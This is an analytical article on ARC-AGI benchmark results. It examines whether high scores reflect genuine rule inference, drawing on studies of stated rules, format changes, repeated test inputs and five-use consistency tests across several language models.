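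Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the hardware. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has well over 100 billion parameters, which would need at least 250 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, but the four processors have 96 gigabytes in total. The model consists largely of *experts*, sections of the network that are active only a few at a time. The developers removed some of the experts and stored the rest with three bits per parameter. They then trained the compressed model to recover what it had lost. One selected entry also used weights from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

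Frieder concludes that the result came from many such choices rather than any single component. A comparison with Nguyen and Trinh's entry supports this. They used the same base model, hardware and semi-private tasks, and also gave the model a tool for checking programs, but their best score was 56.67%. So the gap of roughly 30 points came from differences in how the two teams compressed, trained and ran the model.

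Nguyen and Trinh saw the same thing with a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose score rose from 26.81% to 44.03% during their work. They attribute most of the gain to how they ran the model. For example, they gave every test input one long attempt before giving any a second, and they had the model write a program after each answer and check it on the demonstrations. The hardware allowed only about 62,000 tokens per test input, and when the model hit its limit and had to answer at once, it was rarely right.

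This complicates using an ARC score to measure a model. Some of the 30 points surely came from ability that the base model already had and the weaker system failed to bring out. But engineers who know what an ARC puzzle looks like also decided how the agents should write, test and revise programs, and a solver facing a truly unforeseen problem would not have that help.

### Scores of general models

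ARC Prize tests commercial and open models itself, which avoids the problem of comparing scores that companies measured in different ways. These are some of the figures in ARC Prize's *Results* as of late November 2026:

| Model | Tested | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% |
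| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 87.5% | 42.4% |
| Reflection Beam 1.0 | October 2026 | 74.0% | 23.5% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | October 2026 | 22.7% | 1.9% |

Ten models in ARC Prize's full table score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves one and a half of the 100 tasks unsolved. The models may all be failing on the same few test inputs, perhaps because the demonstrations for those tasks fit more than one rule. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 no longer separate the best models, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 barely do.

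Models further down the table still score differently on the two versions. Qwen3.8-27B, which anyone can download, matches o3-preview's most expensive result on ARC-AGI-1 but solves less than half of ARC-AGI-2, at $0.45 per task by ARC Prize's measurement. If ARC-AGI-1 scores came from a general ability to infer rules from demonstrations, we would expect it to carry over better to ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same format. A milder explanation is that Qwen3.8-27B can infer simple rules but loses track when several of them interact.

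### How much ARC data helped

Developers have had ARC's public puzzles since 2019, and Gemini 3's use of ARC's colour code suggests that at least one leading model was trained on them. Such training could help a model memorise the answers to test tasks, learn the format, or learn the kinds of rule that ARC's designers like.

Memorised answers can't explain the best results. Chen's system solved 91.25% of tasks whose answers have never been public, on machines without an internet connection. The semi-private tasks used to test the general models could conceivably have leaked, but a leak isn't needed to explain their scores, since an offline entry can do nearly as well on the private set.

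Learning the format must help a little, because a model that has learned that 3 means green has less to work out. But the ARChitects' system did far worse on the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that learning the format alone helps very little there.

ARC Prize suspects that models have practised on so many similar puzzles that they already know the kinds of rule involved and hardly need to adapt to a hidden puzzle. Chollet and colleagues call this "knowledge overfitting", but they can't measure how much it helps.

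Nguyen and Trinh took NVARC's released network, a small model that averaged 28.96% on the semi-private tasks, and trained it further on 1,920 real ARC tasks. Its average rose to 31.72%. They also generated 95,993 artificial tasks from 12,000 rules, rejecting any task that a shortcut such as copying the input or swapping two colours could solve. Training on these, alone or together with the real tasks, brought no further improvement.

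This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that a developer can reach any ARC score by generating enough puzzles, but doesn't refute it. NVARC had already trained on millions of samples, so it may already have made the easy gains. The artificial tasks were also a poor imitation of ARC. The output had the same dimensions as the input in 10% of their grid pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. A developer with a better generator might do better.

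Small differences between such scores can also arise by chance. Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from identical runs of NVARC's network had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, scored 31.53% on the leaderboard and concluded that neural networks and symbolic search work better together. They may be right, but their score is only 2.6 points above the average Nguyen and Trinh measured for NVARC alone, and variation between runs could account for much of that difference.

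A company could measure how much ARC data contributes to a model's skill by training two versions, one with the data and one without, and testing both on the private tasks. Without such a comparison, the best outside evidence comes from networks trained only on ARC data. Faisal reports that one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is well above what NVARC scored a year earlier with a language model about 50 times as large. The result suggests that specialised training can achieve a lot on these puzzles, but it is also some 60 points below GPT-6.2's score, a large gap that broader training may explain.

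### How ARC Prize and its critics read the scores

ARC Prize sees the scores as a sign of real but limited progress. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reasoning models have "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve new problems. They think these models can adapt to a new task if their training covered the general area and there is a way to check answers. ARC meets both conditions, since the models' training included plenty of grid puzzles and they can test a rule on the demonstrations. Chollet and colleagues say human reasoning does not depend on prior knowledge in the same way.

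That account fits most of the evidence. It explains why adding a harness that checks programs raises scores so much, and why the small networks do better when trained on more ARC puzzles. The contrast with people is less certain, because adults also have decades of experience with shapes, patterns and games.

Their forecast about efficiency held up less well. They judged that reaching 85% was mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing so cheaply would require "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, four teams reached 85% within the contest's budget. By Frieder's description, at least one system near the top was a general model with many engineering choices built around it. The forecast may still be right if efficiency includes the cost of training, which the cost per task leaves out.

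Critics doubt that the puzzles measured anything so broad. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, in response to o3's result, that ARC tasks have a very specific structure. Each has one correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule that fits, and the solver receives all the relevant information at the start. A system can therefore succeed by using this information well, without exploring.

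The Decoder's article complains that developers had optimised for the benchmark. It quotes an observer who pointed out that Poetiq's solver was specific to ARC and might be useless elsewhere. Poetiq replied that although the solver was specialised, the system used to build it was not. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise credited harnesses for much of the progress, but said the models had also needed "real breakthroughs".

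The complaint about specialised software is weaker now, because GPT-6.2 and its rivals are general products that people use for programming and research. The complaint about structure is harder to answer from scores on static puzzles. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solved 92.5% of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 7.78% on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player must explore to learn the rules.

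## Whether a correct answer shows that the intended rule was found

In the puzzle of the three bars, a solver who always paints the leftmost bar will sometimes get the right answer without having found the intended rule. Answer grids can't show how often this happens on real tasks, so Beger and colleagues asked models to state their rules as well. More than a quarter of the right answers from OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that the designers hadn't intended or that didn't fit the demonstrations. The paper first appeared in October 2025 under another title, *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*

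### Asking for the rule

The researchers gave o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all 480 test inputs in ConceptARC. Each model saw the grids as rows of numbers in some runs and as images in others, and it could use Python in some runs. It had one attempt at each test input and had to return a rule in words along with its answer grid. o3 ran at low and medium reasoning effort. The other two had a budget of 16,000 tokens, chosen to approximate o3's medium setting.

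The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into intended, unintended and incorrect ones, using the ConceptARC designers' rules as an answer key. An incorrect rule is one that doesn't fit the demonstrations. They also sorted rules that people had given in the 2023 study by Moskvichev and colleagues.

Mitchell's post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture, describes a task about horizontal and vertical orientation for which three models gave three different kinds of rule. Claude gave a rule about orientation, as nearly all the people did. Gemini's rule used numerical properties of the colour codes, and it fit the demonstrations but led to the wrong grid. o3's rule did not fit the demonstrations, but its grid happened to be right. On accuracy alone, o3 would score higher than Gemini on this task, although Gemini's rule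 explained the demonstrations better.

A solver is more likely to be right by luck when a task leaves few plausible answers. In one task from the same concept group, the answer almost has to contain a cyan line either along the top or down the right side, so a solver that has missed the intended rule will still be right about half the time.

### What lay behind the right answers

Given text and medium effort, o3 got 77.1% of the answers right without Python, slightly above the 73% that people managed on their first guess. Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. The main comparison of rules uses the runs with Python, where all three models scored a little lower. This table shows what kind of rule came with each solver's right answers, in percent:

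| Solver | Answers right | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People, images | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers therefore came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. o3 scored 77.1% in the run without Python, and 32% of its correct answers in that run came with such a rule.

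Some of the unintended rules used the numbers that encode the colours, in which black is 0, blue is 1, red is 2, up to 9. In one task about above and below, some cells of a second colour were out of place. That colour happened to have the higher number in both demonstrations, so o3 wrote a rule about the "largest" colour. A person looking at the picture would have no reason to think red is larger than blue.

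Other rules relied on a feature that was correlated with the intended concept. One task requires the solver to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour that filled the smallest fraction of its bounding box (the tightest rectangle that contains it). This often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom shape, but it fails if the bottom shape is solid and mostly visible while a shape above it is full of holes.

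In the group about overlapping shapes, 71% of the three models' rules that fit the demonstrations were unintended. The figure was 52% for "clean up", where models often used neighbouring cells or simple line patterns instead of recognising whole objects. Many of the models' successes in these two groups are therefore poor evidence that they grasped the concept, although ConceptARC's designers hoped that a high score across a group would be strong evidence of this.

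### Better rules than grids

The models did far worse on puzzles given as images. o3's accuracy without Python fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, and Gemini and Claude scored 4.2% and 5.2%. Python raised o3's score to 29.2%, probably because the model could then use image-processing software, but it barely helped the others.

These scores understate how good the models' rules were. Without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for about 30% of the test inputs, more than five times the share it answered correctly. For the runs with Python, the next table gives the percentage of all 480 test inputs that each model answered correctly and the percentage for which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its answer was right. The figures for rules in text were calculated from the researchers' breakdown.

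| Model | Text: right answer | Text: intended rule | Images: right answer | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

When o3 was given images instead of text, its accuracy fell by 46 points, but the share of its rules that were the intended ones fell by only 17 points. It often found the intended rule but then drew a grid of the wrong size, put an object slightly out of place or confused two colours. Visual errors of this kind appeared in 49% of o3's image answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's.

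Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate a model's competence in text and understate it in images. The claim about images holds for all three models, but the claim about text holds only for o3 and Gemini. In text, Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it gave the right answer. It stated the rule about as often as o3 did, although o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. o3 got more right answers from unintended rules that happened to work, and it was better at applying the rules it found.

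Some of Claude's failures in text were only formatting errors, such as putting brackets around the rows of a grid. When the researchers accepted such answers, its accuracy without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the same as people's, while o3's stayed at 77.1%. Comparing the models by accuracy alone would therefore exaggerate how much better o3 was at finding the intended ideas.

### Whether models use the rules they state

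These conclusions depend on the models having used the rules they stated. The researchers found that the stated rule described the accompanying grid in more than 90% of cases for every model, in both text and images. They must have overlooked some visual errors, since o3's rules matched 97% of its image answers even though about a fifth of all its answers paired the intended rule with a wrong grid.

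A match between a solver's stated rule and its grid is good evidence that the two are connected, but it can't show which rule the solver used when two rules produce the same grid. If the bars are 6, 2 and 4 cells tall from left to right, the leftmost bar is also the tallest, so a solver that used "leftmost" could say "tallest" and its explanation would still match its answer. A model could also reach its answer in a less orderly way and then describe it neatly. In a post, Mitchell accepts that stated rules are only "a first approximation" to an explanation of why a solver gave its answer.

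Wrong answers provide better evidence on this point. If a model states an unintended rule and gives the wrong answer that follows from it, the rule explains a mistake that the intended rule would not have produced. This was common for o3, which stated an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations in 52% of its wrong answers when it received the tasks as text and could use Python.

The sorting also involved judgement. One researcher classified each rule, another reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. To test reliability, four people independently sorted the same 192 rules. On average, any two of them agreed on 85% of the rules. Their kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.70 out of a possible 1. That is good enough to trust a gap as large as the one between o3 and people, provided the errors don't consistently favour either people or the model. They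 might, because a rule's wording often reveals whether a person or a model wrote it.

A single run does not reliably predict what a model will do on a particular puzzle. The researchers repeated part of the test three times, without Python, and the overall rates were stable, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the test inputs. Across all its text runs, o3 stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the test inputs, so it could often find a rule that it missed on another run.

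None of the runs used high reasoning effort, and it is hard to predict how more effort would change the rules the models state. Without Python, going from low to medium effort raised o3's accuracy on text inputs by 9 points but its share of intended rules by only about one point. Most of the additional rules that fit the demonstrations were unintended. With Python, the same increase in effort raised its share of intended rules from 48% to 57%. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026, and there seems to be no comparable study of the models that now lead ARC Prize's tables.

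### The missing human rules

The evidence about people is less complete. The 2023 study collected no rules for wrong answers, and the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules for right ones. Excluding the unclassified rules raises the share of people's right answers with an unintended or incorrect rule from 7% to 9%. If all the unclassified rules were shortcuts, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is very unlikely, since they include responses from people who didn't answer the question, but the real gap between people and o3 could be somewhat smaller than in the headline figures.

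People also worked from coloured pictures, while o3 was given rows of numbers in the text runs. People given the numbers might use numerical shortcuts too, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are addressing other people's claim that models' high scores on the number format show humanlike abstraction. How people solve the number version doesn't affect that argument, though it would affect how unusual the models' shortcuts are.

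o3's image runs offer a rough check. When it saw pictures and could use Python, 30% of its right answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The number format is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, o3 may have used Python to turn the pictures back into numbers, and a model that misreads a picture can produce a rule that looks like a shortcut.

The researchers also counted words in the rules and found that people more often mentioned objects, lines and shapes, while models more often mentioned cells, rows and values. This fits the idea that people think in terms of objects and models in terms of grids, but it is weak evidence because anyone given a table of numbers is likely to talk about rows and values.

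In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) partly fill the gap about wrong answers by studying mistakes that people made on ARC-AGI-1. For each wrong answer, they used a language model to edit a few lines of a program that solves the task, and kept any edited program that reproduced the mistake exactly. This method reproduced about half of the wrong answers. They then ran the programs they had kept on the demonstrations to see how much of the evidence each one explained.

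In one task, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent mistake matched a program that paints the rightmost shape red. That rule works on the first two demonstrations but fails on the third, so those who used it probably settled on it early without checking it against every demonstration.

People's mistakes seem rarely to come from a rule that fits all the demonstrations. Of the human mistakes that the method could reproduce, 21% came from programs that fit some of the demonstrations and only 1.7% from programs that fit all of them. For the reasoning model Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 40% and 6.7% on a smaller set of tasks. Its mistakes were therefore more likely than people's to come from a rule that fit all the demonstrations.

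That 6.7% is still far below the 52% for o3's wrong answers on ConceptARC. The models and tasks differ, but the difference in method may matter more. LeGris and colleagues searched for programs a few edits away from the intended one, so they were unlikely to find a rule about odd and even colour codes. Their figures are more useful for comparing people with a model than for estimating how common unintended rules are.

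### Replacing the numbers with symbols

If models exploit the number code, changing it should hurt them. Beger and colleagues tested this on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. The puzzles stayed the same in every other way. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved them twice in each format at medium effort, with these results:

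| Tasks | Numbers, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the number code by training on ARC tasks, and that it may also have used numerical shortcuts. Chollet and colleagues observed that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without being told about it, which fits the first explanation. GPT-5.2's training data might also have included the public tasks and their answers, which would be harder to recall in an unfamiliar format.

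But symbols may be harder for a language model to read and write. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* compared nine ways of writing the grids as text, including one that used symbols. Poor choices lowered performance by roughly 10% compared with comma-separated numbers, and some formats did much worse. Awkward formatting could therefore account for a good part of GPT-5.2's losses, which were about 18% of its ARC-AGI-1 score and 34% of its ARC-AGI-2 score.

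A cleaner test would keep the digits and shuffle which colour each one stands for. The grids would be just as easy to read, but they would no longer use the familiar code. A numerical shortcut would often fail, because the out-of-place colour in the demonstrations might no longer have the higher number.

The symbol results show that GPT-5.2's scores in the standard format overstate how well it handles the same puzzles in another form. But GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks without the number code, so the results don't show that the code explains most of its success.

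### Whether an unintended rule is a mistake

Downes (2025), in a short commentary on the ConceptARC study, objects that the demonstrations don't determine the rule and that solvers have to guess the test author's intent. On this view, a model isn't wrong to find a different rule that fits all the demonstrations. According to *PotARCin*, an answer can be wrong by the designer's rule and still follow from another rule that explains the demonstrations. Unfamiliar rules can even be valuable. Beger and colleagues say that a system looking for new patterns in protein sequences may benefit from reasoning in ways that people don't.

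One argument against unintended rules is that a system needs to grasp the abstractions people use to generalise as people expect and explain itself in terms they understand. The test results give some support to the point about generalisation. In o3's text run with Python, 137 rules fit the demonstrations but were unintended, and only 76 of these (55%) led to the right answer. A solver that relies on such rules will often fail on a new grid.

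The designer's rule decides which answers count as right, so Downes could reply that this is circular. But the designer's choice of rule isn't arbitrary if other people make it independently. At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 test inputs, and when people answered correctly and their rule could be classified, it was the intended one 91% of the time. Most people who solve these puzzles evidently share the designers' sense of what is natural, which is an assumption behind both ARC and ConceptARC.

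An unintended rule is not necessarily a reasoning error, but it undermines the claim that a correct answer reveals humanlike abstraction. People have often used ARC scores as evidence for that claim. Chollet's narrower question is whether a solver can infer a workable rule from a few demonstrations, and by that standard an unintended rule that keeps working on new inputs should count as a success.

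Some of the rules the researchers classed as unintended would probably keep working on new inputs. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. This rule doesn't use the idea of a container, but it is a reasonable way to compute what is outside a closed shape. Claude's rule about the smallest share of a bounding box is much more fragile, but it would have given the right answer on all three test inputs in its task. Neither ConceptARC's score nor the label "unintended" distinguishes a rule like Gemini's from one like Claude's.

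## Whether a rule once found can be used again and in other ways

Someone who has worked out that the tallest bar turns red can apply the rule to any new grid, spot a grid in which the wrong bar is red, or make up a similar puzzle. Researchers can therefore learn more about what a model has inferred by giving it many inputs for the same rule or by having it use the rule in other ways.

GPT-4o did badly on an early test of this kind. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, had it attempt 400 ARC training tasks five times each, and it solved 83 of them at least once. They then gave it 100 new test inputs for each task it had solved. On 58% of these tasks, it got fewer than one in ten right. It reached 60% on only eight, which had simple rules such as mirroring a pattern or swapping colours.

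This probably makes GPT-4o look worse than it was. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded once in five attempts, so some of the 83 successes may have been lucky. The new inputs also came from the RE-ARC generator, which sometimes extends a rule further than the demonstrations suggest. Two studies from 2026 use newer models and take more care over the inputs.

### Building 1,600 tasks from parts

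Mondorf and colleagues wrote a program that builds each task from three parts. The *layout* determines what is in the grid, the *selector* picks the objects or regions to change, and the *action* changes them. For example, a layout might contain a hollow yellow rectangle and some red cells. If the selector picks the cells inside the rectangle and the action turns them green, the result is an "inside and outside" task. If the selector instead picks the cells above a reference object, the result is an "above and below" task.

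Each concept limits which parts can go together. "Inside and outside" mainly limits the selector, so the chosen objects may change colour, disappear or move, while "Count" mainly limits the action. The program has 20 families of layout, 15 of selector and 28 of action, enough to make thousands of different tasks.

The resulting dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 tasks for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Every task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. After the team repaired the faulty tasks, a second reviewer checked all 1,600 and rejected four. An annotator who didn't know the labels named the intended concept for 97% of the tasks, so the tasks seem to be about the concepts they are labeled with.

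Of the eight reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B did best, answering 63.48% of test inputs correctly. Gemma-4-31B followed with 58.0% and GPT-OSS-120B with 45.4%. The next table compares Qwen3.5-27B's percentage scores on some of the concepts with those on the original ConceptARC.

| Concept | ConceptARC-100 | Original ConceptARC |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 83 | 98 |
| Extend to boundary | 81 | 94 |
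| Above and below | 73 | 93 |
| Inside and outside | 58 | 80 |
| Order | 40 | 73 |
| Same and different | 36 | 96 |
| Count | 33 | 91 |

The model was good at rules that depend on where things are and poor at rules that require comparing or counting them. The evidence of weakness is strongest for "order", because it was also the model's worst concept on the original tasks. The drops on "same and different" and "count" are harder to interpret because of doubts about training data and about differences between the two sets.

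### Right once, but not ten times

Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one test input for 93.21% of the tasks, but all ten for only 23.17%. Getting ten answers right in a row is hard for any solver that makes mistakes, so these figures can make the model seem more inconsistent than it is. If each answer had an independent 63.48% chance of being right, the model would get all ten right on about 1% of the tasks (0.6348^10). At the other extreme, a solver with the same average accuracy that either knew a task's rule or didn't would get all ten right on 63% of the tasks and none right on the rest.

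| | All ten right | Some right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 23% | 70% | 7% |
| Independent errors | 1% | 99% | Almost 0% |
| All or nothing | 63% | 0% | 37% |

Success therefore clusters by task far more than it would by chance, which suggests that the model does find some rules. But on most tasks it got only some of the answers right, averaging slightly under six out of ten.

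A score of six out of ten on a ConceptARC-100 task can have several causes. The model may have used an unintended rule that works on some inputs, or it may have known the intended rule and drawn some grids badly. A solver that knew every rule but drew one grid in ten wrong would get all ten right on only 35% of the tasks. The model also answered each test input in a separate session, so it had to find the rule ten times and may not have found the same one each time. KiVA reports a similar inconsistency, with models changing their answers when the options were reshuffled. ConceptARC-100 doesn't collect the models' rules, so its scores can't be used to tell which cause was responsible.

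A faulty task could also produce partial success if its demonstrations left the rule ambiguous. Mondorf and colleagues checked for this by pooling the models' answers. Between them, the models solved all ten inputs for 68.88% of the tasks, so most of Qwen3.5-27B's failures were on inputs that some model could solve. For the remaining 31%, we have to rely on the human reviewers to rule out faulty tasks.

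The same pattern appears on the original ConceptARC, even with only three test inputs per task. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a system that got 77.9% of the test inputs right within two attempts and solved 59.4% of the tasks completely. If its errors had been independent, it would have completely solved 47%. The paper argues that a correctly inferred rule should work on every input, so it takes the 52 partly solved tasks as evidence that the system applied its rules inconsistently.

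Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, report a similar gap for VARC, a small network that treats the grids as pictures. At its best, VARC got 57.1% of test inputs and 37.5% of tasks right, again with two attempts. It would have solved only 19% of the tasks if its correct answers were scattered at random, so the paper overstates the case when it describes them as scattered across the tasks.

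### What 24 demonstrations changed

Models may fail because three demonstrations give them too little information. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by training networks from scratch on ConceptARC-100's demonstrations. With three demonstrations per task, VARC got 17.6% of the test inputs right and solved 2% of the tasks completely. The Tiny Recursive Model got 7.4% of the inputs right and solved 0.1% of the tasks completely.

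When retrained with 24 demonstrations per task, VARC got 77.4% of the same test inputs right and got all ten right on 58.3% of the tasks, which is better than any of the reasoning models. So a network with only 18 million parameters can carry out most of these rules reliably once it has enough examples.

The comparison with the reasoning models is unfair because they saw three demonstrations and had no training on these particular tasks. VARC's result illustrates the difference between having a skill and acquiring it efficiently. It needed eight times as much evidence per rule, and Chollet's formula would count that extra experience against it. Testing the reasoning models with 24 demonstrations would help show why they fail. If their scores also rose sharply, that would suggest they had been settling on the wrong rules, while a small gain would suggest they had trouble applying the right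 ones.

Deliège and colleagues examined more closely what VARC can reuse. VARC stores what it has learned about each task in a *task vector*, a list of 512 numbers. For each new task, they trained only this vector, so the network had to express the new rule in terms of what it had already learned. Their simplest tasks each moved a single cell by up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically, in either direction, which makes 121 possible rules.

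After training on some of these moves, VARC could usually do a new one if it had seen at least two others with the same horizontal shift and two with the same vertical shift. It could not make moves outside the range it had trained on. When it had trained only on purely horizontal and vertical moves, it could not combine them into a diagonal one. The researchers also could not find a vector that added a move of one and a move of three to make a move of four.

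A person who understood "one to the right" and "three to the right" would not have this problem. The experiment tested one small network with most of its weights frozen, so it provides little evidence about large language models. But it shows that a solver can apply dozens of related rules perfectly without an idea of movement that it can extend.

### Tasks that look alike to a model

If a model has a general idea of "inside and outside", we might expect it to represent all tasks about that idea similarly. Mondorf and colleagues tested this by recording the activity inside Qwen3.5-27B just after it had read a task's third demonstration. They then calculated how often a task's activity was closer to that of a task with the same label than to that of one with a different label. A score of 50% would mean the label made no difference.

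In the network's early layers, tasks with the same layout were closest together. By the middle layers, the action mattered most. At the peak, the scores were 73.4% for the action, 64.5% for the concept, 62.5% for the layout and 57.7% for the selector. Tasks that recolour objects were near each other even when they belonged to different concepts and had quite different rules.

Tasks with the same action also tend to look alike, which could have produced the grouping. The researchers repeated the comparison using only tasks that resembled each other in layout, size, colours and number of changed cells. The score for actions fell only to 71.6%. A simple measure of visual features, with no model, scored 60.0% under the same conditions.

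This is decent evidence that the model has some general notion of operations such as recolouring and moving. It is less clear that the model lacks the concepts ConceptARC was built around. The score for concepts was well above chance, and an action label such as "mark the centre" is narrower than a concept label, so tasks that share an action label are bound to have more in common. We also don't know how people would group these tasks, and they might well put all the recolouring puzzles together.

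Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the model uses this structure when it solves a task. They suggest testing this by shifting a task's internal activity towards, for example, the "moving" group and seeing whether the model starts to move things.

### Five uses of one rule

ConceptARC-100 requires the same kind of answer ten times, while PotARCin, a benchmark by Beger and colleagues, requires different kinds. PotARCin's name alludes to *Potemkin understanding*, a term from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025).

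Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam can show what a student understands because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake. Someone who defines a haiku correctly can almost certainly recognise one. An exam is a valid test for a model only if the model's misunderstandings follow the same patterns as people's.

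This assumption failed for the seven models tested. The models correctly defined 94% of the concepts, which came from literature, game theory and psychology. But when they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time to produce or edit an example of it. They also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples they were given, where guessing would misclassify half. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

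PotARCin applies the same idea to ARC's rules and adds a fifth use, working backwards from an output. For the puzzle in which the tallest of three bars turns red, for example, the solver would see the usual demonstrations in a new session for each use.

| Use | What the solver also gets | A correct response | Could a solver with the rule "leftmost" pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | A test input | A Python program that paints the tallest bar red | No |
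| Classify | Five before-and-after pairs, including 2, 5, 3 with the 2 red | "Invalid" for that pair, and the right verdict on the other four | No |
| Generate | Nothing | A new pair, such as 6, 3, 1 with the 6 red | Yes, if its leftmost bar is also the tallest |
| Edit | A faulty pair, such as 2, 5, 3 with the 3 red | The same bars with the 5 red | Only by luck |
| Invert | An output, such as 2, 5, 3 with the 5 red | The same bars, all grey | Yes, by turning the red bar grey |

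Beger and colleagues check all the answers with a program. Each task has a *verifier* that turns any input into the output the intended rule requires. To make new examples, they chose a generator that stays close to the original demonstrations.

Some of the five uses are more demanding than others. A model's program has to work on about 300 examples, while an inversion has to work only once. Classification requires five correct verdicts, so a model that judged each pair with 95% accuracy would pass only 77% of the time. As the table shows, a solver can generate or invert examples without having the intended rule. The researchers noticed that models often produced the simplest example that would pass for these two uses.

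### Scores on the five uses

Beger and colleagues tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, which they judge harder than ARC-AGI-1 and easier than ARC-AGI-2. The figures below are percentages of tasks, averaged over two runs. "All five" means the model passed every use of the rule.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1: output grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five | P-ARC: output grid | P-ARC: all five |
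|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

On ARC-AGI-1, the models' scores dropped by 25 to 52 points when they had to apply each rule correctly in all five ways. The puzzles had been public for years, and at least some of the models had trained on them. Every model did best at inverting the rule and worst at either defining it or classifying pairs.

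The models' ranking also changed. Gemini and Claude scored almost the same on output grids, but Gemini was 20.6 points ahead on the five uses. Kimi scored lowest on output grids but nearly twice as high as MiniMax on the five uses. Kimi wrote a correct program for 64.5% of the tasks and drew the right grid for slightly fewer, so its low grid score may have had more to do with drawing than with finding rules.

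On P-ARC, no model passed all five uses on more than 8% of the tasks. Part of the reason is that the tasks were hard. GPT-5.4 drew the right grid for only 31% of them. But its five-use score also fell relative to its grid score, from more than half of it on ARC-AGI-1 to about a fifth on P-ARC. The order of the models on P-ARC means little, because 8% is about four tasks per run.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

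Even a model that uses its rule equally well in all five tests is less likely to pass all of them than to pass any one. With an independent 85% chance on each test, it would pass all five only 44% of the time. A large drop was therefore to be expected, and its size alone is not evidence of poor understanding.

Beger and colleagues therefore calculated how often each model would have passed all five uses if its successes had been independent. For GPT-5.4 on ARC-AGI-1, the calculated rate was 34.0% and the actual rate was 46.6%. Every model scored above its calculated rate, by 7 to 19 points. As on ConceptARC-100, successes cluster by task, as we would expect if models grasp some rules well and others badly.

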